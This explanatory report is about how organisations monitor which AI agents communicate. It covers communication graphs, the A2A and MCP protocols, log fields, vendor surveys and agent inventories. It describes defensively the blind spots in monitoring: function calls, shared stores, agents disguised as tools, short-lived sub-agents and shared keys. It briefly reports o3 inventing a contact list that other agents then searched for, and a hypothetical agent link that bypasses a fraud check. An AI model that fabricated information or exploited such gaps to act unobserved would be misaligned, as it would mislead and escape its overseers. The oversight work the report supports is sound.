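# Monitoring which AI agents talk to each other inside organisations

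## What agents send each other, and what a record of it must contain

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model plans a step, the software carries it out with a tool (a search, a database query, a payment order) and returns the result to the model, which then plans the next step. Companies use agents to write code, sort documents and answer customers, and some agents now hand work to other agents. Monitoring this traffic means keeping a record of which agents exist, which of them pass messages or files to which, and on whose behalf. Shapira (2026) argues in *AI Agents Are Talking, Are You Listening?* that most organisations cannot produce such a record. Shapira is chief technology officer of Reco, a security vendor, and so has a commercial interest in this claim.

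An *instance* is one running copy of an agent. Two instances can share a name, a model and a configuration and still do different things, because each has its own history of instructions and results. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) therefore count every instance as a separate agent in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government. A *sub-agent* is an agent that another agent starts to do part of its task. In coding tools, one agent routinely splits a job among several sub-agents that work in parallel. A *delegation chain* is the sequence of agents through which a task passes, from the first request to the final action. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) doubt that the person at the start of a long chain can reasonably audit the agents at the far end.

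An insurer might have five agents. Intake reads a new claim, Policy Lookup finds out what the customer's policy covers, Fraud Check scores the claim, Payment sends the money, and Reporting enters the result in the company's books. The designers planned four links: Intake to Policy Lookup, Intake to Fraud Check, Fraud Check to Payment, and Payment to Reporting. One day Policy Lookup sends a request to Payment. This unplanned link opens a route from Intake to Payment that bypasses Fraud Check.

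Reid and colleagues consulted insurers, financial firms, online marketplaces and startups, and found that deliberate coordination between agents was still rare by the middle of 2026. The exceptions were coding tools and productivity agents working for different employees, which could encounter each other in shared documents, calendars and codebases. The sample was small and the market changes quickly, but these accidental encounters matter for monitoring because nobody documents unplanned links.

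### Four ways a message passes

The simplest way for agents to exchange messages is within one program. *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* (Schifter, 2026) describes Buzz, an assistant at the cloud data company Eon, in which a root agent picks a specialist agent, hands over the question and assembles the reply. About twenty specialists run in the same service as the root agent, which reaches them by ordinary function calls. Such calls need not cross a network, so network monitoring can miss them.

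Three of Eon's specialists had to leave that program, one because it held production credentials that the assistant should not have. Eon reached them over A2A (Agent2Agent), an open protocol that lets one agent find another and send it tasks. Google published it in April 2025, and version 1.0 followed in March 2026 (Ghumare, 2026, *A2A v1.0*). An agent that accepts work publishes an *agent card*, a small file at a fixed web address that lists its skills, its endpoints and how to authenticate. The calling agent reads the card and sends a message. The remote agent either answers at once or opens a task with its own identifier. The task then moves through states such as working, completed or failed.

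The caller sees the card, the task's states and whatever the remote agent returns. It does not see the remote agent's model, memory or tools, and the A2A specification makes this opacity a guiding principle. A record kept by the caller therefore covers only what passes between the two agents. The chain of calls is also broken at every step, because each interaction is a new A2A request and, as *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (2026) points out, the intermediary becomes the direct caller of the next agent. If the insurer used A2A, Payment would see Fraud Check as its caller, but would not see Intake or the employee who opened the claim. Eon had this problem and put the user's identity in a field meant for grouping messages, which worked because Eon controlled both ends.

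MCP (Model Context Protocol) is an open protocol that agents use to call tools and data sources. A host program runs one client for each server it connects to, and each server offers tools that the model can choose to call. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) specifies that a server cannot read the whole conversation or see into other servers. In the version released in July (Model Context Protocol, 2026), every request includes the client's name and version, and the tool's name is in a header that a gateway can read without opening the message. A log of such a call might show that an application named "my-app" called a tool named "search".

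A reader can't tell from that entry whether "search" is a database or another language model in a loop. A2A Project's *A2A and MCP* raises the possibility of an agent offering its skills as MCP-style tools. Eon does something similar on the calling side. It generates a tool for each remote agent from the agent's card, and the orchestrating model picks among them as it would among any tools. So an organisation that files MCP traffic under "tools" and A2A traffic under "agents" will undercount its agent-to-agent links. If the insurer's Policy Lookup reached Payment through a tool called "send_transfer", the log would show an ordinary tool call.

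The last route is a shared store, any place where one agent can write and another can read. The agent that writes there doesn't address its message to anyone. In the AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share a digital workspace, OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people and told Claude Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet created an empty file with the list's name. Reid and colleagues report that the other agents then treated the file as proof that the list existed, and four agents spent four days searching for it. *Single-Agent Monitoring Records Nodes, Not Edges* (2026), a post by the security vendor Kovrr, counts caches, ticket systems and wikis among such stores and cites reports that agents at a frontier laboratory traded messages through a build cache.

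### The permitted graph and the observed graph

Draw each agent as a point and each direction of contact as an arrow, and the result is a *communication graph*. Dangol (2026), in *From Privacy to Workflow Integrity*, gives a formal version. Each message m leaves behind a descriptor

obs(m) = (src, dst, t, ℓ, d),

that is, its sender, receiver, time, length and direction. The content is absent. The graph collects these descriptors into links, each with its timing, frequency and volume. Dangol's concern is how much an outsider could learn from encrypted traffic, but the same five items are a sensible minimum for an organisation watching its own agents. They do need help in two places. The senders and receivers are network addresses, so someone must still map addresses to agents. And a function call or a shared file may produce no network message at all.

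The number of possible links grows quickly. Each of n agents could send to n − 1 others, so there are n(n − 1) possible directed links. That is 20 for the insurer's five agents, 2,450 for 50 agents and 999,000 for 1,000. Each running copy of an agent also counts, so if the insurer runs ten copies of each agent, its graph has 50 points. Most of the possible links will never carry anything, so it helps to know in advance which ones should.

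Writers use "communication graph" for two things. *Norm-Governed Multi-Agent Decision-Making in Simulator-Coupled Environments* (2025), which models reinsurance decisions, defines it as a set of pairs (i, j) such that agent i *may* send messages to agent j. This is a *permitted graph*, which contains the links that configuration and access rights allow, whether or not agents use them. Dangol uses the term for an *observed graph*, which contains the links that a monitoring record shows were in use.

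Source code is one place to look for the permitted graph. *AgentFlow* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that extracts agents, their tools, their shared memory and the handoffs between them from the code of agent applications. Whether a handoff happens depends on the model's output at run time, so AgentFlow includes every handoff that the code makes possible. It represents shared memory as a path from the agent that writes to the store, through the store, to the agent that reads from it. In a sample of 100 open-source projects, it found 50 agent-to-agent connections. Three existing inventory tools found none because they listed components but not these connections. AgentFlow needs source code built on one of five frameworks, so it cannot analyse an agent that a company has bought as a finished product.

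Even a complete reading of the code can miss links that access rights allow. The insurer's configuration names four links. But if Payment accepts any request with a valid company credential, all four other agents can reach it, and the link from Policy Lookup was always permitted even though it was in nobody's design. Permission to give orders can also differ from permission to receive results. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) makes this distinction by separating a control graph from a message graph. For example, Fraud Check might send its scores to Reporting without having the right to assign it work.

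Comparing the two graphs shows which links are permitted but never observed, and the insurer could probably withdraw permission for these. It also shows any observed links that appear in no design, which need an explanation. An unobserved link may still be in use, though, because the monitoring may not cover its channel.

### Which agents, which links, whose authority

People usually say that organisations lack "visibility", a term that covers several questions that need different records. The insurer can have a perfect list of its five agents without knowing that Policy Lookup has called Payment. It can also know about the call without knowing what Policy Lookup asked for or who authorised the transfer.

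Authority is the hardest of these to recover later. Suppose the Payment agent is working under two instructions, one from a claims handler to settle a claim and one from a finance manager to refund a premium, and makes two transfers a minute apart. If the log records the time, the agent, the action and the sequence of calls but has no field for the instruction, either transfer could have been made under either instruction. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (Mishra and Sharad, 2026) proves in general that when no recorded field encodes the delegation, more than one assignment of actions to delegations fits the same records.

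The proof is that swapping the assignments leaves the written record unchanged. The worked example fails because it contrasts grouping six events by request with grouping them by tool, and both give the same groups. The result still holds, and is close to true by definition. In practice, it means the system has to record the authority at the moment of the action. Mishra and Sharad accordingly keep a graph of who delegated to whom separate from the graph of which step caused which, because one instruction can cover many unconnected actions.

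### What only the links reveal

Kovrr lists several properties that exist only between agents and argues that no single agent's record can show them. It offers no measurements, and the claim is slightly too strong, but most of the list is sound.

From either side, a loop looks like a series of ordinary messages and replies. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), researchers deliberately started a conversation between two agents that lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). That is under 7,000 tokens a day, too few to trigger most alarms on cost or volume. An earlier accidental "loop" turned out to include a person who stepped in every few messages and kept the agents writing. A record of which agents talk to each other should therefore also include the people who send them messages.

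An agent in a chain also can't see how long the chain is. Reporting can identify Payment as its caller, but it can't determine whether the request began one step earlier or six.

Kovrr overstates its point about convergence, where many agents draw on one resource. Payment's own log would show convergence, provided it names each caller. If every agent used a database through one shared account, the database's log would show only that the account was busy. Names are also needed to detect a call between two agents that have never communicated before. If Policy Lookup calls Payment for the first time, Policy Lookup's log holds one successful outgoing call, Payment's holds one incoming request with a valid credential, and both entries look normal. Only someone who has both names and a history of which agents normally call each other can see that the request is unusual.

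The user's original request can also get lost as agents pass it on. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) says this usually happens when an orchestrating agent summarises the user's task and passes a partial description to a sub-agent, which then calls a tool with a credential that identifies the software but not the user. At the insurer, a handler's "pay once the repair invoice arrives" might reach Payment as "covered, pay". *Signed but Not Safe* (2026) cites several studies from this year in which handoffs lost constraints with no attacker involved. It adds that a cryptographic signature on a message does not ensure that the message reflects what the user wanted.

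How fast the loss builds up is less certain. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) assumes that each handoff loses the same share ε of the intent, so that k handoffs lose 1 − (1 − ε)^k. With ε at 3 per cent, five handoffs lose about 14 per cent and ten lose about 26 per cent. The 3 per cent is also an assumption, so the formula shows how small losses compound but not how large they are in practice.

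Keeping better logs for each agent separately does not fix this. The logs sit in different systems, often under different names for the same agent, and nobody can reliably join them unless the entries share an identifier. One way to supply that identifier is to pass a trace context along with each call.

### The fields of a record

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) proposes a log entry for every A2A call, with the caller, the receiver, the task, the parent step, the authorisation, the time and the outcome. That covers much of what the questions above require. It has no separate field for the instance, the channel or the person at the start of the chain. With those added, the insurer's entry for the undesigned request might look like this:

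| Field | Example entry | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Sender and receiver | Policy Lookup to Payment | Drawing the link |
| Instances | Copy 3 to copy 1 | Telling identical agents apart |
| Channel | MCP tool call | Finding agents behind tools |
| Time, size, outcome | 10:42, 1.2 kB, completed | Spotting loops and bursts |
| Task and parent step | Claim 5521, step started by Intake | Joining links into a chain |
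| Authority | Claims handler's order to settle | Tracing the action to a person |
| Content | Text of the request | Comparing it with the original |

Only the content field can show whether the agents passed on the original request intact, but recording it also fills the log with customers' data. The insurer could leave this field out and still find the link from Policy Lookup to Payment.

When agents communicate through a shared store, the monitoring system has to build a row like this from two events. If one agent writes a file at 10:42 and another opens it at 16:10, neither event includes both agents' names, so the system has to infer the link.

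## How many organisations can see this traffic, and why most cannot

The most direct estimate of how many organisations have such a record comes from Gravitee's *State of AI Agent Security 2026*, in which 24.4 per cent of respondents claimed full visibility into the communication between their agents. Gravitee sells software for managing agents and APIs (application programming interfaces, the sets of requests that programs accept from one another). nocode.tech's *88% of Companies Have Already Seen AI Agent Security Failures* (2026), an opinion piece that promotes software platforms, credits the figure to Gravitee and gives the sample as 919 organisations. Shadow AI Watch instead reports the sample as 919 participants, several of whom could work for the same firm.

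### Tracing the 24.4 per cent

Gravitee's survey results come from two groups of people. Shadow AI Watch describes one group, of 919 people, as a mix of leaders and technical staff, mostly in telecommunications, finance, manufacturing, healthcare and transport. The other group was 750 chief technology officers and technology vice-presidents, 500 in the United States and 250 in Britain. The polling firm Opinion Matters questioned them in December 2025. News stories often quote results from both groups as if they came from one.

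The report came out on 4 February 2026, according to Shadow AI Watch, and Intelligibberish's *88% of Organizations Report AI Agent Security Incidents* (2026) quoted several of its figures on 21 February. nocode.tech dates the report to "this summer", probably by mistake, since its article repeats figures that were already circulating in February. Treating the two dates as separate surveys would make a single measurement look like a steady trend.

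Enterprise DNA's *92% of Businesses Have No Visibility Into Their AI Agents* also credits the figure, rounded to 24 per cent, to a different survey, which Cybersecurity Insiders ran with the identity vendor Saviynt. The figure isn't in the list of that survey's results at the start of the article. It appears several paragraphs later, next to a statement that more than half of all agents run without security oversight or logging, which also appears to come from Gravitee.

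Sources disagree on whether that neighbouring figure counts monitored or unmonitored agents. Gravitee's press release says 47 per cent of agents are not actively monitored. Intelligibberish says 47.1 per cent are, and in CSO Online's *1.5 million AI agents are at risk of going rogue* a security executive comments on the 53 per cent that aren't. The release also gives a figure of more than 1.5 million ungoverned agents out of 3 million. That fits 53 per cent (1.59 million) better than 47 per cent (1.41 million), though the release says "over 3 million" in one place, so 47 per cent remains possible. nocode.tech gives average monitoring coverage as 52 per cent, which is closer to Gravitee's version. Perhaps the two groups answered differently, or perhaps somebody swapped "monitored" and "unmonitored". In either version, about half of the agents are unmonitored.

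The wording matters more for the 24.4 per cent. nocode.tech says these organisations can see what their agents say to each other, while Enterprise DNA says they can see *which* agents communicate. An insurer that logged every link but no content would fit only Enterprise DNA's description. Neither the articles nor the press release give the question that respondents answered.

### What the other surveys asked

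Salt Security, which sells API protection, asked about the broader category of machine-to-machine traffic. Schwake (2026), Salt's head of product marketing, reports in *The Era of Agentic Security is Here* that 48.9 per cent of organisations cannot see this traffic. Schwake calls them "entirely" blind at the top of the post and "essentially" blind further down. According to Salt Security's *As AI Agents Outpace Security, Most Organizations Face an Unsecured API Surge* (2026), the survey covered 327 security professionals in early 2026, 24 per cent of whom had a fully automated inventory of their APIs.

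Machine-to-machine traffic covers any program that calls another, such as a payroll system sending a file to a bank, so much of it may not involve agents. It excludes function calls inside one program, such as those between most of Eon's agents.

Salt Security's later survey, *AI and API Security Trends 2026 (H2)* (2026), asked how long respondents would need to determine everything a particular agent did yesterday. This is a better question than one about "visibility" because respondents can more easily picture doing the task. Only 15.7 per cent could do it in minutes, and 64.5 per cent would need hours or days of manual work. Just 12.5 per cent could consistently follow the path from instruction through tools and APIs to outcome for all their agents. However, the summary gives no sample size, and the time question concerns one agent's actions, so a firm could reconstruct those actions in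 minutes and still not know which other agent had asked for them.

Another statistic in circulation, that only 17 per cent of organisations continuously monitor interactions between agents, comes from Akto, which sells agent security software. *The State of Agentic AI Security 2025* (Vineet, 2025) lists it alongside findings that 38 per cent monitor prompts, tool calls and outputs from end to end, and that 21 per cent have a fully up-to-date inventory of agents, MCP servers, tools and connections. Akto's *The 2025 State of Agentic AI Security Report* (2025) gives the sample only as "100+" security and AI leaders. If the sample was 100, then 17 per cent is 17 people, and even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about seven points either way. The word "continuously" also excludes firms that review their logs only once a week.

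Akto's findings have also changed slightly in retelling. Digital Commerce 360 (2025) describes the 38 per cent as including cases where "instructions chain across systems", which comes close to following a whole delegation chain, but Vineet's wording is narrower. OODA Loop's *Most enterprises can’t stop stage-three AI agent threats, VentureBeat survey finds* credits Gravitee with finding that 21 per cent have runtime visibility, a number suspiciously close to Akto's inventory figure.

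The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit association, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals in January 2026 about agents, but not about the links between them. Token Security, which sells software for discovering agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire. Of the respondents, 68 per cent said they were highly confident in their visibility of agents. Yet 82 per cent had discovered an agent in the past year that they hadn't known about, and 41 per cent had done so more than once.

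Splunk, a monitoring company owned by Cisco, has the largest and most recent sample. *Avoid the hidden costs of AI agents* (Gibson, 2026) reports on Splunk's October survey of 2,050 people in IT operations and engineering across ten countries. Monitoring AI was a priority for 87 per cent, but 54 per cent had no clear business outcome tied to it, and 56 per cent couldn't measure things such as the quality of a model's responses. These results show that organisations want to monitor AI and struggle to do it, but none of the results Gibson reports is about which agents communicate.

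### How far to trust the answers

One way to compare the surveys is to ask what a favourable answer would tell the insurer about Policy Lookup's undesigned call to Payment.

| Survey | Respondents | Favourable answer | Would the insurer find the call? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitee, as nocode.tech reports it | 919 | Full visibility into agents' communication | Yes, if "full" includes tool calls |
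| Salt Security, early 2026 | 327 | Can see machine-to-machine traffic | Perhaps, as traffic between two addresses |
| Akto, 2025 | 100+ | Continuously monitors agent-to-agent interactions | Probably, unless it files MCP calls under tools |
| Cloud Security Alliance with Token Security, January 2026 | 418 | High confidence in visibility into agents | Not necessarily; it may only know that both agents exist |
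| Splunk, as Gibson reports it, October 2026 | 2,050 | Monitoring AI is a priority | No |

Companies that sell monitoring or agent security paid for these surveys. That can affect which questions people are asked, how strict the standard for a "yes" is and which results reach a press release, though it doesn't make the numbers false. For example, when a question asks about "full" visibility, anyone with a single doubt has to answer no.

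The share of organisations with "visibility" ranges from 8 to 68 per cent, depending on the question. In the Saviynt survey, 92 per cent lacked full visibility into AI identities, leaving 8 per cent who had it. Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026) reports that fewer than half of more than 300 security executives could confidently say where their agents were and what those agents could access. TechRadar's *Love and hate* reports that 54 per cent of 353 IT professionals surveyed by SailPoint, another identity vendor, claimed full awareness of the data their agents could reach. The highest figure, 68 per cent, comes from the Cloud Security Alliance.

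Osterman Research's *Some thoughts on Salt Security’s State of AI and API security report* (2026), an outside reading, describes the gap between deploying agents and securing them as a recurring finding in most of the research Osterman sees and conducts. This is some support, but it is weaker if companies with the same commercial interest pay for much of that research.

Another weakness of the questions about communication is that a firm whose agents never exchange anything could truthfully answer that it doesn't monitor agent-to-agent traffic. Reid and colleagues found that deliberate coordination between agents was still rare in mid-2026. Shadow AI Watch reports Gravitee's figure that 25.5 per cent of deployed agents can create other agents and give them tasks. Neither Vineet nor nocode.tech separates firms that have such agents from firms that don't, so the 17 and 24.4 per cent may mix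 organisations that can't see this traffic with organisations that have none.

*Millions of AI agents are running unsupervised, survey warns* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that 750 technology executives in a later Gravitee survey accounted for 7,239,650 agents across American and British businesses. Such a precise total is hard to take seriously, because respondents can't count agents they don't know about and so many firms keep finding ones they had missed.

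In Salt's later survey, 32.9 per cent of respondents said they had found an unauthorised, shadow or misconfigured MCP server in the past year. But when Salt's researchers looked at customers' environments in August 2026, they saw MCP infrastructure *of any kind* in only 21.6 per cent. One would expect the second figure to be larger, because it includes every type of MCP server. The mismatch doesn't prove that people answered wrongly, since respondents and customers are different populations and Salt's tools may not reach servers on employees' laptops. But it does suggest treating either percentage as a rough guide.

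### Confident organisations that keep finding agents

The best evidence in these surveys comes from the Cloud Security Alliance, because the same people reported both their confidence and their experience. In its survey of 418 people, 68 per cent said they were confident in their visibility, and 82 per cent said they had found an unknown agent within the past year. If both shares cover all respondents, at least 50 per cent, or about 209 people, must have given both answers. At least 73 per cent or so of the confident respondents had therefore found an unknown agent.

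Finding an unknown agent could be a sign of good visibility. A firm might have bought a discovery tool, found twenty agents and then become justifiably confident. The percentages can't rule this out, because they don't show whether the confidence came before or after the discoveries. They also don't support the headline on the Cloud Security Alliance's press release, that 82 per cent of enterprises *have* unknown agents, since an agent is no longer unknown once someone has found it. The favourable explanation is less convincing for the 41 per cent who made such discoveries repeatedly. The Alliance suggests that many organisations have enough visibility for day-to-day operations but not enough for governance, which seems about right.

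Other surveys show the same pattern. Delinea's *2026 Identity Security Report* (2026) found that 82 per cent of organisations were very confident that they could discover the non-human identities with access to their production systems, but fewer than one in three checked their inventory or access patterns in real time to see whether discovery was working. Monte Carlo, which sells data monitoring, reports that half of the leaders it surveyed had already discovered an agent using data or systems they didn't know about. According to nocode.tech, a follow-up by Gravitee in April 2026 found that confidence in visibility had risen nine percentage points in four months, while the share of agents being monitored had barely changed. All of these figures come from vendors, but with them the argument no longer depends on how strictly a vendor defined "full".

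Each unknown agent affects many possible links in the communication graph. Suppose a company runs 50 agents and knows about 45 of them. Of the 2,450 possible directed links, only 45 × 44 = 1,980 connect two known agents. The five unknown agents are a tenth of the total but affect the other 470 links, or 19 per cent. A monitoring system might still see a message from one of the five, but nobody could identify the sender.

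Fairly good evidence supports the claim that most organisations lack a complete record, but the exact share that has one is not well established. The 24.4 per cent figure is best read as self-reports from one vendor's respondents.

### Why nobody has the record

Individual departments often bring agents into an organisation. Enterprise DNA cites Microsoft 365 Copilot and Salesforce Agentforce as examples of products that business units roll out, often before any formal security review. Cloud Security Alliance's *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026) describes adoption as decentralised, with most organisations using several platforms and running agents in IT, security, engineering and customer-facing work. At the insurer, the claims department might buy Intake and Policy Lookup as features of its case-handling software while the finance department builds Payment itself. Each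 department would know its own agents and have little reason to ask about the other's.

The unknown agents in the Alliance's survey with Token Security came from these same places. Respondents most often found them in internal automation and scripting environments (51 per cent) and on language-model platforms (47 per cent), followed by workflows that developers had made for their own use and by purchased software with built-in automation (40 per cent each). Some agents run outside company accounts, in personal accounts where the employer has no log of what happens. One practitioner in Gravitee's report, quoted by Shadow AI Watch, said "we have all been using our own personal accounts with the agents".

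Haste makes this worse, because a department in a hurry will register its agent later, if at all. Mitchell reports that eight in ten organisations in Gravitee's later survey felt pressure to deploy agents before security was fully in place. For more than a third of respondents, the pressure came from the boardroom.

Each platform keeps its own log. Shapira points out that two agents are connected only while a chain of actions runs. Afterwards, the logs of, say, Salesforce, Slack and Google Drive hold separate API calls, and none of them shows the whole chain. Lists of agents are also split between systems. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that 60 per cent of organisations keep a registry in a custom or standalone database, 42 per cent in an identity provider (the system that handles logins), 34 per cent in an internal service registry and 17 per cent on a third-party agent platform. These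 add up to 153 per cent, so many organisations must have more than one registry.

People who build agents see the effects of poor visibility when something breaks. Only 47 per cent of the builders in Monte Carlo's survey said their systems were easy to trace from end to end, and most were piecing together several tools and logs or doing a lot of manual work. Their largest blind spot, which 62 per cent named, was agent behaviour, which includes what happens between agents.

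Splunk's respondents are more positive. According to Gibson, 67 per cent use a single monitoring platform, and the share whose monitoring and security teams exchange data rose from 74 to 84 per cent in a year. This is compatible with the less positive findings because a central platform holds only what other programs send to it. The insurer's case-handling software, for example, may keep its agents' activity in its own log unless someone arranges an export. Sending everything also costs money, and many organisations already find the cost high.

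Even when all the logs are in one place, somebody has to be responsible for reading across them. Mitchell reports that 7 per cent of organisations in Gravitee's survey had named a single person accountable for how their agents behave. Those that had done so chose different offices, including the chief information officer, the chief data officer and the chief product officer. Responsibility for a link between departments is harder still to assign. The claims department is responsible for Policy Lookup and the finance department for Payment, but neither is responsible for the request from one agent to the other. Neither department has a fault to investigate if both agents work as intended.

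The tools that operations teams already have don't help much. A typical dashboard shows how many requests succeeded, how many failed and how long they took. Policy Lookup's call to Payment would appear as another successful request, with a response code of 200 and a delay of perhaps 300 milliseconds. The dashboard would flag the call if it failed, but a failed call would have done no harm. Levine, Lejeail and Mooney, in *What we learned about AI agent security by monitoring our agents*, report a similar problem at the monitoring company Datadog, where application logs could capture an agent's last API call without the prompt that led to it.

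Delayed monitoring is also a problem. Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026) describes monitoring as largely periodic, at 59 per cent, and Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* reports that 39 per cent of respondents used only logging and monitoring after the fact to control agents' sensitive actions. A later review can still find a link that lasted two seconds if the log recorded which agent made the request, which agent received it and what was requested. The insurer's dashboard has no columns for these details. To add a column for the requesting agent, the insurer needs a separate name for each agent, which it won't have if Intake and Policy Lookup both sign in with the claims department's credential.

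## Finding the agents and telling them apart

A company has to find its agents before it can name them. Microsoft's *Agent sprawl is the next identity sprawl* lists questions a security team should be able to answer: how many agents exist, who created them, what they connect to and what data they can reach. Companies usually need several kinds of record to answer them all, and each kind misses some agents.

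### Where an inventory comes from

The easiest place to start is the platform where someone built the agent. A platform such as Amazon Bedrock or Salesforce Agentforce has to store each agent's name, instructions and tools to run it, so an administrator can export a list of its agents. The list is reliable, but it covers only that platform. It also shows agent definitions rather than running copies, so if the insurer runs ten copies of Payment, the platform lists Payment once.

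An organisation whose agents use A2A can also search for agent cards. A scanner requests the card from its fixed address on every server in the internal network and keeps any it receives. This can find unregistered agents, but only if they accept work over the network. At Eon, it could find the three specialists that moved out of the main program but would miss the twenty or so that stayed inside. A card also doesn't list the agent's callers, so even a complete set of cards would give the insurer only the agents in its communication graph, not which agents call which.

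Sign-in records help find agents that departments bought without telling anyone. When an employee connects an outside agent to a company mailbox, the identity provider stores an access grant with the application's name, the employee's name and the rights the employee granted. Later sign-ins show when the application used those rights. But an application listed as "Claims Assistant" could be an agent or an ordinary program. An agent that uses a fixed API key may not appear at all, because it sends the key directly to the service and never signs in.

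A company can look for agents on employees' laptops by scanning for agent software, running processes and configuration files that name MCP servers. *Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that local agents make it hard to keep a central store of agent identities and encourage people to leave credentials in local files. Those credentials can help a scan, because a key in a configuration file shows which service the agent can call. Scans of company laptops don't cover the personal accounts that some of Gravitee's respondents used.

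A company can find agents in source code before anyone runs them, and a program such as AgentFlow can also find the links between them. Both require the company to have the code.

Searches like these are presumably how 82 per cent of the Cloud Security Alliance's respondents found agents they hadn't known about. The searches can also count the same agent more than once. The insurer's Payment agent might appear as "Payment" on its platform, as a service account in the sign-in records and as a server address in the search for cards. Unless someone matches these entries, the inventory will list three agents instead of one.

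### Agents that live for seconds

A scan detects only the agents running at that moment, which makes it a poor way to find short-lived sub-agents. Suppose a scan runs every T seconds, and a sub-agent starts at a random moment and runs for L seconds, where L is less than T. The chance that a scan catches it is L/T. An hourly scan therefore has a 30/3,600 chance, or about 0.8 per cent, of catching a sub-agent that runs for 30 seconds. If a coding tool starts 1,000 such sub-agents a day, hourly scans will catch about eight of them, and a daily scan will usually catch none.

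More frequent scans wouldn't solve this, because a sub-agent often runs inside the same process as its parent, so the scanner detects only one program. The platform may also have no separate definition for a sub-agent that its parent created for one job, and a sub-agent that reuses its parent's credential creates no sign-in of its own. Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture* points out that company identity systems are designed for human users, while an agent may run for minutes and delegate to sub-agents whose permissions derive from its own.

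The better approach is to record the sub-agent when it starts. The software that starts it already has the parent's identity, the task and the time, so it only needs to generate an identifier and record all four. The insurer would then keep a short list of agents with their owners, plus a much longer log of instances. This works only if the software records these items, and the buyer of a finished product often can't add that feature.

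### What one commercial registry shows

Microsoft sells a registry called Agent 365, which works with Entra Agent ID, Microsoft's system for managing agents' identities. Semperis, an identity security vendor, describes Agent 365 as the place to discover, monitor and govern agents across a company. Microsoft says the registry covers agents from its own AI platforms, agents from partners, and any agents the customer registers. Entries list each agent's publisher, platform, owner, permissions, and access to data and tools.

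Microsoft's registry sync feature, which is still in preview, imports agents from Amazon Bedrock, Google Vertex AI, Salesforce Agentforce and Databricks Genie. Microsoft leaves scheduled syncs to a future release, so an administrator has to start each one manually, and a new agent may be missing from the registry until the next sync.

The setup instructions also indicate what the import contains. For Bedrock, Microsoft asks for permission to list and read agents, their aliases and their versions, but not to list running sessions, so the ten copies of Payment would presumably appear as one entry. It also asks for permission to run and delete agents, so the insurer should guard the inventory's own credential carefully.

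Neither of the two maps now in Agent 365 quite fits the "complete map of connections among agents, users, and resources" that Microsoft (2025) promised at the product's launch.

The main Agent Map groups agents by platform and counts those that have no owner or are managed outside Agent 365. According to a Microsoft product announcement, when an administrator selects an agent, the map draws its connections to other agents. But the guide to the map doesn't explain whether a line between two agents means that one has permission to call the other or that it has done so. An administrator who wants to compare the permitted graph with the observed graph needs to know which.

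The Single Agent Map, also a preview, is clearer. It shows activity over the past 7 or 30 days, with thicker lines for more interactions. Microsoft's description of the map includes one agent and up to 50 each of its users and tools, but no other agents. If other agents reach an agent through a tool, as they might reach Payment through "send_transfer", that agent would presumably appear only as the tool. The map also covers only agents that send activity data to Agent 365.

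The main map's usage filters also work only for smaller customers. Microsoft's guide gives the limit as 4,000 agents in one note and 4,000 users in another.

An earlier version of the registry may have been closer to a communication graph. Semperis recalls a preview with agent instances, agent cards and "collections", which controlled which agents could discover one another. Microsoft's current public documentation focuses more on a company-wide inventory. As part of this change, Microsoft introduced a new registration interface on 1 May and set 15 June as the retirement date for the old one. Its *Agent Registry API transition to Agent 365* (2026) warned that agents would stop working unless customers registered them again.

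### A name for each copy, and a person behind it

NIST recommends giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and access rights, and binding these to the user or system that operates the agent. Microsoft adds a human sponsor, who reviews the agent's permissions and checks that the company still needs the agent. US and allied cybersecurity agencies have published similar guidance, which Enterprise Security Tech summarises as treating every agent as a distinct identity with narrow privileges.

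At the insurer, a full name might be "Payment, copy 3, owned by the finance manager". Each part has a use. If copy 3 starts sending duplicate transfers, the insurer can stop it and leave the other nine running. With one name for all ten, it would have to stop the lot or guess. The owner's name tells the investigator whom to call. It also goes out of date when the owner leaves, which is why Microsoft's map counts ownerless agents and lets an administrator assign a replacement. (The replacement must have a licence for Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant.)

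Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper, ask whether an agent's identity data should be fixed or should change with the task. With a fixed name, the insurer can see that Policy Lookup has never called Payment before, but can't tell the agent's separate runs apart. A new name for every task separates the runs but makes each one look like a new agent. The obvious solution is to give the agent a permanent name and each run a temporary one, though somebody then has to maintain the table that connects them.

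SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is an existing standard for issuing such names. Its companion software, SPIRE, checks facts about a running program, such as which machine it runs on and under which account, and then issues a cryptographic identity that lets the program prove who it is without a stored password. Because the identity belongs to the program, SPIRE would normally give a single identity to most of Eon's agents, which share one service. Copies of the same program often share an identity too. The software that runs the agents would have to add more specific names itself.

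### When agents share a key

Many companies fall far short of this level of detail. In Gravitee's survey, 45.6 per cent of respondents relied on shared keys. A survey by the technology news site VentureBeat found that 32 per cent gave their agents separate identities. The surveys used different samples and questions, and a firm could use separate identities in one system and a shared key in another.

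An API key is a long string that a program sends with its request. NIST objects that the key doesn't prove who sent the request, because any person or program that has the key can use it. If the insurer's Fraud Check and Payment agents share a key, and the log records both as "claims-key", the log doesn't show which agent made a given request.

| What happened | Log with separate keys | Log with a shared key |
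|---|---|---|
| Intake asks for a fraud score | Intake to Fraud Check | Intake to claims-key |
| Fraud Check approves a payment | Fraud Check to Payment | claims-key to claims-key |
| Payment reports the transfer | Payment to Reporting | claims-key to Reporting |
| Intake skips the check and asks for payment | Intake to Payment | Intake to claims-key |

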